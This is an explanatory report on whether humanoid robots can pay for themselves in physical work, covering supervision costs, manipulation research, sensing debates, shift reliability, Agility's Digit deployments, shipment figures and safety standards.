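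In the base case, a robot does $50,000 worth of human work a year. Its share of the supervisor costs $25,000 and upkeep costs $10,000, which leaves $15,000 in savings. At that rate, the $100,000 system would take nearly seven years to pay for itself, and it would wear out before then. At full human speed it would pay for itself in about 18 months, or in under nine months if it also worked two shifts. Payback within a few months therefore requires a robot that is nearly as fast as a person or needs hardly any supervision, and that has work for most of the day and night.

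IDTechEx also expects the operating cost of humanoids to fall below $5 an hour by about 2030 at high utilisation. That figure almost certainly excludes supervision, because a supervisor looking after four robots adds $12.50 an hour for each robot. The total is then $17.50 an hour, or $35 per human-equivalent hour if the robot works at half human speed. IDTechEx warns that a robot's hourly cost is not directly comparable with a worker's, and that the cost advantage can shrink considerably at medium or low utilisation.

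### Is it worth automating the whole job?

Supervision is the largest cost in the base case, so a robot that never needed help would be worth a lot. But the last errors are the most expensive to remove, so firms in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* usually stop at partial automation. The evidence comes from computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. The researchers trained a vision model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size. They also surveyed 3,778 people about visual tasks in jobs they knew, including how often workers make mistakes.

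From these data, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates how much of a worker's time each level of accuracy saves. A modest system saves 80% of the work of sorting images into two categories. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large raises the saving only to 91%. For the harder task of sorting into 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

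The result depends heavily on how many users share the cost of development. When each firm builds its own system, full automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for 2.4% of the pay for suitable visual work, partial automation for 8.4%, and neither for the rest. When one system serves the whole US economy, full automation is the cheapest choice for tasks that account for 95.8% of that pay.

Only part of a robot's cost can be shared in this way. A company can copy control software to every machine it sells, but someone still has to build each robot and install it on site. Full automation of physical work should therefore benefit less from scale than full automation of image recognition.

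The last few errors cost more in physical work than in computer vision. A vision system can queue difficult images for later review, but a robot that drops a board or jams a drill stops until a person arrives, and *Physical AI* notes that delays in handing over control make human help less effective. In the base case, a robot that needed no supervisor would save $25,000 a year, or $125,000 over its five-year life. A contractor could therefore pay more than twice as much for the system and still save money.

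It is also unclear whether eliminating a robot's last errors always takes so much training. In Voigt and Haddadin's tests, the method that solved every task used 160 attempts per training run, compared with 500 for trial and error. However, it relied on a description of contact that people had supplied.

Partial automation is the norm on building sites so far. Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* describes a study of ten construction robots that found human oversight was still necessary in 80% of cases. That fits the prediction that firms will stop short of full automation but doesn't confirm it, since there may have been no robot that could do the job alone at any price.

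## How well can robots handle objects and tools?

The cost of a robot's work depends more on its speed and how much supervision it needs than on its price. Speed and supervision both depend on manipulation, which is how well the robot can grasp, move, join and use things. Manipulation has improved quickly since 2023. Robots can now unlock doors and spread peanut butter in laboratories, and can sometimes fold towels in unfamiliar homes. But they work slowly and fail often, and most building work is heavier and allows less error than these tasks.

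### Why easy things are hard

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers did well at things adults find difficult, such as board games, and badly at things small children find easy. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* quotes his view that matching a one-year-old's skills was "difficult or impossible" for a computer.

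One explanation for robots' clumsiness comes from Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which argues that evolution tuned human minds for handling objects, so people do it without thinking and can't explain how. Programmers therefore can't write the skill down as instructions, and a language model can't learn it from text, because nobody posts a detailed account of how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. If this is right, robots are clumsy mainly because they lack the right data.

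Objects are physically difficult to handle because they respond to contact in different ways, as a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water do when a robot picks them up. Robots can dance and do backflips partly because, as the head of one robotics company told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Much of what matters in handling objects is also invisible. Friction and clamping determine whether a plug slides into a socket or jams, but Voigt and Haddadin point out that neither can be reliably seen. Simulators don't supply this information, because even the best ones treat parts as rigid.

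Contact also turns small errors of position into large forces. Suppose an arm tries to reach a point slightly inside a wall. It pushes on the wall with a force of roughly

F = k·e + d·v

where e is the gap between where the arm is trying to be and where the wall stops it, k is the arm's stiffness, v is how fast the gap is changing, and d is damping, the effect of a shock absorber. An arm with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre that is 1 mm out pushes with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg bag. With a stiffness of 1,000, the same error produces 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple.

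Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to set k and d in software, a technique called force control. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) gives the example of a robot writing on a whiteboard. The arm is soft in the direction of the board, so it doesn't crush the pen, and stiff along the board, so the letters come out straight. But someone has to know the robot, the surroundings and the task in detail to choose the values.

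A robot without good force control can still avoid breaking things by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do safely by going very slowly. According to Quanta Magazine, this is partly why Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, moves like a gymnast but slows down to grasp a car part. The low relative speeds in the cost calculations are therefore partly due to poor control, which faster motors would not fix.

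### From programmed motion to learned control

An industrial arm usually repeats a programmed series of positions, which works as long as the parts arrive in the same place. A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor data into the next movement, so it can handle a towel that is crumpled differently each time.

Engineers train these networks for walking by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries something, gets a score and gradually favours whatever scored well. The robot can practise millions of times in simulation because a floor is easy to simulate. Objects that bend and stick are hard to simulate, so developers of manipulation systems rely much more on examples from people.

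Programming and learning can also be combined. In Voigt and Haddadin's successful method, engineers specify the stages of an insertion and how springy the arm should be, and the robot finds the best values for 33 settings by practising on the real parts. This takes less than an hour per task because the engineers have already supplied most of the physics.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

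Most of the recent progress in general-purpose manipulation comes from large neural networks trained on many tasks at once. The best-known type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced these models in 2023.

Training usually starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator may wear a headset and hold controllers while a computer records the camera images and every movement. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who has worked at Google and OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that the operator does the task hundreds of times.

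To train a network on these recordings, developers often start with a model already trained on text and images, which can recognise a teapot and associate it with holding water. They then give it one moment from a recording, along with the instruction, and have it predict the person's next movement. The training program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, then repeats this for a very large number of moments.

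Variety in the training recordings greatly affects how well a robot performs. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its π0.5 model with different parts of the data left out. In familiar conditions, the full version succeeded 83% of the time. Leaving out images and text from the web made almost no difference (82%), but leaving out recordings from other kinds of robot cut the rate to 67%, and leaving out recordings that fixed robots had made in many other places cut it to 57%. The web data did help in unfamiliar conditions, where the full version followed its instructions 94% of the time, against 80% without web data and 33% without the recordings from other places.

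The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on recordings of one job. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples of turning a sock inside out.

A large network is too slow to decide on every tiny movement, so it issues commands in short bursts, known as action chunks. The robot carries out one burst while the network processes new images and prepares the next. *Helix* describes a system from the Californian humanoid maker Figure that splits the work between two networks. A slow one interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one turns the result into 200 commands a second. Long bursts make a robot slow to react when something slips, but planning too often can make it lose track of what it was doing. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that giving the network the recent positions of the robot's hands, torso and head allowed it to plan more often without losing track.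 The robot could then correct its grip mid-movement when a package shifted.

A robot that only imitates people will also copy their hesitations and mistakes. Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts can improve on this, because it rewards quick successes whether a person or the robot produced them. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published such a method, which aims to raise both a robot's success rate and the amount of work it completes.

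### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 household tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. The tasks include going through a self-closing door, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and cleaning a greasy pan. He chose tasks that he thought would need better hands or a sense of touch, and expected it to take a year to a year and a half before robots could do the hardest.

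Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of the tasks in about three and a half months. Scientific American counts 11 because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool that the rules did not allow. The company missed only one other gold task, hanging a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve.

Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an existing model, π0.6, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The company also gave the same recordings to a model that had learned from images and text but not from other robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way on average. This is strong evidence that experience with one set of tasks helps a robot learn another.

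The robots, though, took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a robot with that speed and a 52% success rate does about 5% to 13% as much work as a person. For the robots to have any chance of paying for themselves, one supervisor would have to oversee at least eight of the fastest or 20 of the slowest, while about half of their attempts failed.

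Physical Intelligence was not trying to maximize the success rate, and says it left out the reinforcement learning that might have raised it. A bigger uncertainty is how well the robots handle new objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities, notes that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks.

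Holson published a harder list of tasks in January 2026, including hammering a nail, catching an egg without breaking it, making a bed and taking out the rubbish. Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of these by about the start of September. Later that month Figure's robots made beds in unfamiliar homes, but Figure judged them by its own criteria, not Holson's. The full list therefore remained unmet, although robots had completed the original one sooner than Holson expected.

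### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model is one of the most informative so far because it measured generalisation, a robot's ability to cope with places and objects it was not trained on. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 humanoid tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. Figure had collected no recordings in those homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the tasks. Only the homes and objects were new, because the robot had learned the three tasks elsewhere.

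Each task had 140 trials. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly succeeded or if a person had to step in for safety. The control was an identical network that learned the three tasks from the same recordings as Helix 2.5, but without first training on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. The counts below come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026).

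| Task | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make the bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the top, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

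Figure's own text gives the total without Index as 9%, but the counts come to 8.3%.

The control shows that training on human behaviour is much better than no earlier training, but not that it is better than the usual starting point, a model trained on text and images, which Figure had used for its previous system, Helix 02. Figure compared the two systems separately. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as many task recordings, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where it was tested.

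The robot had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, so it could spend 15 minutes on a floor that a person would clear in a couple of minutes.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports criticism of Figure's results from two rivals. Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics also makes a home robot, objected that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, said the results proved that learning by imitation does not generalise. Ensslen goes too far, because a robot that makes two beds out of three in homes it has never seen has generalised to some extent. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, since the robot failed 183 times.

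Sunday's own system, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), but each trial involved one garment, while Figure's involved four towels. If the outcome for each item is independent, Figure's 62% success rate on four towels implies about 89% per towel, and its 40% on about 14 toys implies roughly 94% per toy. On these estimates, Figure's robot handled single toys better than single towels, and did worse on the toy task only because that task involved more items. Sunday's robot is still well ahead per item, but Figure's also had to walk around an unfamiliar room.

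Figure also trained models on four amounts of human data, each double the last. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling, and Figure could forecast the result for the largest set from the smaller ones. It has committed $3.5 billion to computing power, partly because of this pattern. But the experiment did not measure completed tasks, and nobody yet knows how much a given fall in error would raise a 56% success rate.

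### Learning from one demonstration

If robots could learn from a few examples, teaching them would cost almost nothing. On 20 August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Shortly afterwards Skild AI said its S1 model could do the same from one video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. At the North American rate for recordings, one of the 176 sock demonstrations would cost about $13.

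Understanding AI gives no success rates for either announcement, so it is unclear how often the robots got the new tasks right. It is also unclear how different those tasks were from the ones they had trained on. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, says that coping with a new background is basically solved, at least at his company. He contrasts this with a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then meets one with buckles. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to need about ten times as much data. One-demonstration learning would spare the person teaching the robot from collecting that extra data, but the developer would still have to do an enormous amount of training beforehand.

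General-purpose AI models offer another way to control robots. 极客公园 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect, because it can attempt a physical task without special training, look at what went wrong and try something else. Many vision-language-action models tend to repeat the same failing movement. But GPT-6 is not yet a fast or steady way to control a robot.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

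Developers disagree about whether more data of the current kind will be enough. Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic and former MIT professor who founded the robot maker Rethink Robotics, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video and teleoperation leave out most of what makes hands skilful. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

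Brooks also disputes the common argument from the success of language models. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge amounts of data, but in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suits human senses or language. People have ways to record and replay sound, pictures and text, but nothing comparable for touch. More video can't supply the missing touch data, because cameras don't record it.

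Physical Intelligence and Sunday reply that cameras capture more than Brooks allows. Both companies put cameras on the robot's wrists, close to its fingers. When the robot grips something, the rubber on its fingers bends, and often the object does too. The network can learn to judge the force from that bending. Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without any, and he now says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. Russ Tedrake of MIT adds that today's robots are very capable when a person teleoperates them, so they mainly need better control, not better hardware. He favours collecting data on a large scale.

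Tedrake's point is strong because a teleoperator usually can't feel what the robot touches and still gets the job done. But the teleoperator has a lifetime of experience touching things and can guess how hard a jar lid will resist. A robot would have to learn this from recordings that contain no forces. The numbed-fingers experiment can also support either side. The woman did eventually light the match, which suggests that sight and the remaining senses can partly replace touch, though the task takes much longer. Robots that rely on cameras have a similar problem.

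Voigt and Haddadin's tests are the most direct evidence for Brooks's side, at least for tight fits. The robots that learned by trial and error succeeded in about 6% of attempts when they had little built-in knowledge of physics. Adding more knowledge raised the rate to 46% in the best set-up, still far below the method that had a full description of contact. But these robots learned each task from scratch, without the broad training that helped Physical Intelligence and Figure so much, so the result doesn't prove that a much larger model would fail. According to Voigt and Haddadin, reported success rates for large models exceed 99% only on narrow, repeated tasks that tolerate errors of about a centimetre, such as folding laundry.

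Engineers who build these systems now partly agree with Brooks. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that no useful autonomous humanoid will work by controlling position alone. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, was surprised at how far her models got without other sensing, but thinks that even an internet-sized collection of movement data would probably not be enough on its own. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the whole design of vision-language-action models is wrong.

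Figure, which Brooks criticises for relying on video, has since added touch sensing. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits fingertip sensors and palm cameras with new skills such as picking out single pills. Cameras and more data will probably be enough for moving, folding and tidying, but jobs such as fitting a pipe into a tight coupling will probably need force measurements in the data, force feedback in the control system, or both.

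### What site work would need

Few of these tests resemble building work. None of Holson's original 15 tasks involves a power tool or a heavy load, and Figure's involved toys, towels and bedding. Furniture assembly and cable connection are the closest to a joiner's or an electrician's work, but both were a long way from practical use when Rivière and Denain reviewed them in February 2026. The best furniture robot held planks in place while a person put in all the screws, and one plank needed special handles. Another robot plugged in four types of rigid connector every time, but took 27 seconds for each. No one had tried using a robot to connect the cables inside a computer case, where space is tight and the view is poor, as they often are for an electrician working inside a wall.

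Weight would be a problem too. According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), Figure 03 can carry up to 20 kg and run for five hours. One sheet of plasterboard would use its whole carrying capacity, and a worker also has to hold the sheet against the studs while driving the first screws. Working near the floor is also hard for legged robots. When researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University teleoperated a humanoid in 2025, its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched.

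Force control matters more with tools because they push back on the robot. A drill suddenly meets no resistance when it breaks through the far side of a board, and a grinder pulls sideways when it catches. A robot that controls only its position will push too hard or lurch when this happens. An engineer can program a fixed machine for one tool and one material, but a general-purpose robot would have to judge the force for each new combination.

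Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and the robot can't recover from a failure, a job of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. In one Figure demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes, but Figure gave no error rate, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. Without recovery, a robot would need to succeed at 98.9% of its actions to finish such a sequence half the time. At 99% per action, it would almost never finish a job of 500 actions.

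Robots can finish far more long jobs if they correct their own mistakes. If the robot in the 500-action job noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would finish about 60% of the time. Helix 2.5 sometimes steps back, changes its stance and tries again, which may matter as much on a construction site as a better first attempt. But some mistakes, such as drilling through a water pipe, don't allow a second try.

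A robot also has to remember what it has done. Its sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far more than a model can process at once. Physical Intelligence's most recent model as of September 2026 compresses its earlier observations into text and can remember up to 15 minutes. That is long enough to make a sandwich, but a decorator needs to remember which wall got its first coat this morning, and a plumber needs to remember which joints are still untested.

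Some developers, including Théophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, would have general-purpose AI models plan the day and give a robot one five- to ten-minute task at a time. Understanding AI doubts that the work divides so neatly, because people often change their plans based on what they find partway through a task. On a renovation, for instance, a worker may open up a wall and find a rotten stud. The planning model would get this information only if the robot recognised the problem and stopped.

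## Can robots keep working through a full shift?

Small errors compound over a shift, as they do over a single long task. If a robot can't recover from mistakes, it finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time when it gets 99% of steps right. It finishes 90% of the time at 99.9% per step, and 99% of the time at 99.99%.

### How failures limit the supervision ratio

In a factory, a person usually steps in when a robot fails, so the cost of failures depends on how often they happen and how long each one takes to fix. Let T be the average time a robot works between interventions, and t the time a person spends on each one, including walking over and finding out what went wrong. Each robot then takes up t minutes of the person's time in every T + t minutes, so the largest number of robots that one person can look after is

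n = (T + t)/t = 1 + T/t

Suppose each step takes 30 seconds and each intervention takes five minutes. A robot that gets 99% of steps right works for about 50 minutes between failures, and one person can look after at most 11 such robots. At 99.9%, the robot works for 500 minutes, about a full shift, and one person can look after at most 101.

A supervisor can't work that close to the limit, because failures come at random and several robots may stop at once. If 11 robots each fail every 50 minutes on average, each would work only about 76% of the time, compared with 91% if help always came immediately. With five robots, each would work about 87%. It is therefore safer to plan for about half the limit, which is five robots per supervisor at 99% and 50 at 99.9%.

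In the base case, a human-equivalent hour costs $50 with five robots per supervisor, the same as an hour of the worker's time, and $32 with 50 robots per supervisor. Improving from 99.9% to 99.99% would save less than $2 more, because the supervisor is already a small part of the cost.

Making interventions longer lowers the limit as much as making them more frequent. If each takes 15 minutes instead of five, the limit at 99% per step falls from 11 robots to four. Buyers therefore need to know both T and t, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor's analysis, found that nobody publishes the share of humanoids' tasks that need a person or the hours each robot works.

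### Humanoids on production lines

Michael Tam, chief brand officer of UBTech, a Shenzhen company that supplies humanoids to carmakers, said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*). UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027. With the other base-case values unchanged, a human-equivalent hour costs $92 at 30% of human speed, $55 at 50% and $34 at 80%.

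Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the newspaper that 80% might be enough for factories because robots don't take breaks or holidays. A robot working at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. But somebody would have to be available for all 20 hours, and when Tam spoke, a person also had to change the Walker's hands between tasks. Tam also said manufacturers were rushing to order humanoids to avoid falling behind competitors. The orders are therefore weak evidence that the robots save money.

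Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours during 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours is about six months of work for one robot.

Figure reports few hardware failures but gives no count of interventions, and Assembly Magazine notes that the company released no data on how well the robots met their performance goals. The forearm failed most often. It has to fit three directions of movement into a narrow space, where heat is also hard to remove.

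The strongest result for a single shift comes from China. Nexithon Technologies reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, or one every 12.6 seconds. The robot also cut the time for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9, so the two times probably describe the same job. The true failure rate could still be about one in 760 tasks, or one failure every 2.7 hours at that speed. Even then, one person could look after about 16 robots if each intervention took five minutes.

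Companies carefully choose the tasks that produce such results. Understanding AI explains that humanoids get jobs that vary too much for ordinary automation but not too much for current AI. The Galbot robot that picks boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse, for example, took around 40 seconds per item in May 2026, or about 90 items an hour. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

### Agility's Digit

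Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has the longest commercial record with humanoid robots. Its Digit robot is about 1.75 metres tall, weighs 65 kg and has bird-like legs and simple grippers. The logistics company GXO signed a contract for Digits in June 2024, after a pilot. At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digits lift plastic totes off wheeled robots and put them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

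GXO says that Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes there. If the total was still close to that in October 2026, the robots had moved an average of about 170 totes per weekday since the contract began. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds could do that in less than an hour. Agility's investor slides list three robots at GXO, so each would have averaged fewer than 60 totes a day. The robots probably spent many days idle or in testing, and the real total may be higher, but the public figures are far from enough to show that the robots can do a full shift's work.

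Nexithon Technologies also reports that Digit was about 98% accurate at GXO while working on a task. If this means that Digit fails on one tote in 50, and it moves one a minute, a person has to help about every 50 minutes, as in the example above. That would allow about five robots per supervisor.

Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts, uses Digits for a similar job at its factory in South Carolina. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* describes the robot carrying 25-pound (11 kg) baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor, which takes about a minute each time. It works two four-hour shifts with a recharging break between them. The worker who used to do the job was promoted to supervisor. A Digit there also loads an industrial washer. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports Agility's claim that the robot delivers parts faster than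 the washer can clean them. A faster robot would be no more useful in that job, because the washer sets the speed.

Agility's accounts became public when it filed to list its shares. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours in total, about as much as 32 people working full-time single shifts for a year. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. At the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model, that would cover six months' rent for three or four robots.

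It isn't clear how many Digit robots are at work. Crowe reports that Digit has been at nine customer sites, while Nexithon Technologies describes them as sites that customers have committed to. Schaeffler said in July that it had three Digits working in its US plants, but Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian factories had contracted for seven and were installing three in April.

The filing also gives prices for the next model, Digit v5. A customer can rent one for about $102,000 a year, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Buying one costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life Agility assumes, renting averages $107,000 a year and buying averages $80,000. The table shows the cost per hour of robot work, before supervision.

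| Hours worked a year | Rented | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $53.50 | $40.00 |
| 5,000 (20 hours each weekday) | $21.40 | $16.00 |
| 7,300 (20 hours every day) | $14.70 | $11.00 |

Agility has said that Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour. An entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20 an hour, or about $29 with benefits if they add as much as they do in construction. At the v5 prices, a rented robot has to work about 4,300 hours a year, more than two full shifts a day, to bring its cost down to $25 an hour. At 5,000 hours a year, it costs about $26 an hour, including a $35-an-hour supervisor for every eight robots. Digit would therefore be slightly cheaper than a worker if it matched a person's speed, stayed busy for 20 hours each working day and needed help only rarely.

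A large order partly supports the rental price. One customer has agreed to take 1,000 Digit v5 robots over three years for more than $300 million, or about $100,000 per robot per year. GeekWire reports that the order depends on Agility reaching certain milestones and that Agility doesn't name the customer. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party and will receive warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares, as the robots go into use. The true price may therefore be lower.

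GXO's experience is a better guide, since it has used Digit for more than two years. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said GXO had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. The company is still adding Digits at two more warehouses from early 2027, so it seems satisfied that they can do the job.

### Shipped robots and working robots

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Estimates for the first half of the year differ a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists Counterpoint's figure of more than 22,000, another firm's figure of 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

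Far fewer humanoids do productive work than have been installed. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated in October that customers had installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025, but that only a number in the low thousands were working. Most of the others were for entertainment. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* cites the lowest estimate, from a McKinsey consultant who counted around 200 in factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that somewhat more than 250 Unitree robots do paid work. These figures probably conflict less than they seem to, because a robot that greets shoppers may count as working but doesn't replace anyone on a production line.

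Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives the best breakdown of uses. Most robots shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and data recording. About 19% went to service work such as guiding visitors, and 18%, or about 4,000 robots, went to factories and warehouses. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places.

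Some sources describe a much more industrial market. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that over 70% of first-half shipments were for industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" could include robots rented as dancers or used as shop guides. Helen Fang of HSBC estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. A robot in a factory may be there for a trial or to record data. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told The Irish Times that most humanoids deployed in China were in government-sponsored research centres.

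Counterpoint's figure of 4,000 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of robots doing a worker's job in the first half of 2026 than to an actual count. Reliability improves mainly through hours of real work, so the number of humanoids shipped is a poor guide to how soon they will manage a full shift.

### Heat and batteries

Motors overheat because the heat in their windings rises with the square of the current, and the current rises with the load. Doubling the load therefore roughly quadruples the heat. A motor heats up even when it holds something still. A person can lock their knees while standing with a box, but a robot that stands with bent knees has to keep sending current to its leg motors.

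Reyk Knuhtsen, whose estimate of the G1's working time appears in the cost calculations above, said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most. It then had to cool for 30 minutes to an hour, so it could work only 8% to 14% of the time, compared with a third to 60% now. Understanding AI, which reported his remarks, is unsure whether other makers' robots have the same problem, since Unitree uses cheaper parts to keep prices low.

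At Schaeffler, Digit carries 11 kg baskets for four hours at a time, which suggests that heat isn't a fixed limit on humanoids. But a Digit v5 costs about $200,000, while the standard G1 starts at $12,300. No humanoid yet has both the G1's price and Digit's endurance, so calculations that assume both don't apply to any humanoid now on sale.

The current Digit's battery lasts up to four hours, according to MH&L's *Humanoid Warehouse Robot*. Agility wants the v5 to work more than 20 hours a day with fast charging. If the battery still lasted four hours, each charge would have to take no more than 48 minutes. In August Agility planned to deliver the first v5 robots in December 2026, but by November it had moved early access to the first half of 2027.

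Replacing a robot's battery is quicker than charging it. UBTech's Walker S2 can replace its own battery, which lets it run almost continuously, according to *UBTech*, a commentary from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The factory then has to buy spare batteries and a charging station, and the robot's joints wear out sooner because they work more hours each year.

### Hidden faults and falls

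Some faults appear only after long use. A few Digits that had worked at customers' sites for a while started to fall over when they crouched, because one leg failed. The leg worked normally once the robot stood up. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing until a crouch pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed the cable back in.

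The fault took thousands of steps to develop, so a short demonstration would not have revealed it. Figure's robots took roughly 960 steps an hour at BMW, or nearly 10,000 in a ten-hour shift. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million steps would probably show up only after months of work by one robot, or a few days of work by 50.

Most two-legged robots also have to keep adjusting their balance to stay upright, so they fall over if heat, a flat battery or a loose cable stops the motors. Digit weighs 65 kg and could seriously hurt someone it landed on. A fall can also damage the robot or what it is carrying. A person then has to lift the robot, check it and restart it, which would take far longer than the five minutes in the example above.

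### Keeping robots and people apart

Factories usually put fences around industrial robots because the robots are large and fast (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Agility does the same with Digit, which works behind a plexiglass barrier at Schaeffler because it can't yet detect people nearby. The barrier adds to the system price and takes up floor space. It can also slow interventions, since a supervisor has to stop the robot before going in.

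The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the whole installation, including tools and fences. The revision added earlier guidance for robots that work close to people, such as limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body.

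These rules work well for an arm fixed to the floor, which is usually safe once it stops. A robot balancing on two legs falls if its power is cut. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reported that no safety standard yet existed for such robots. ISO is writing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is finished, a company that wants humanoids to work among its staff has to make its own case that they are safe.

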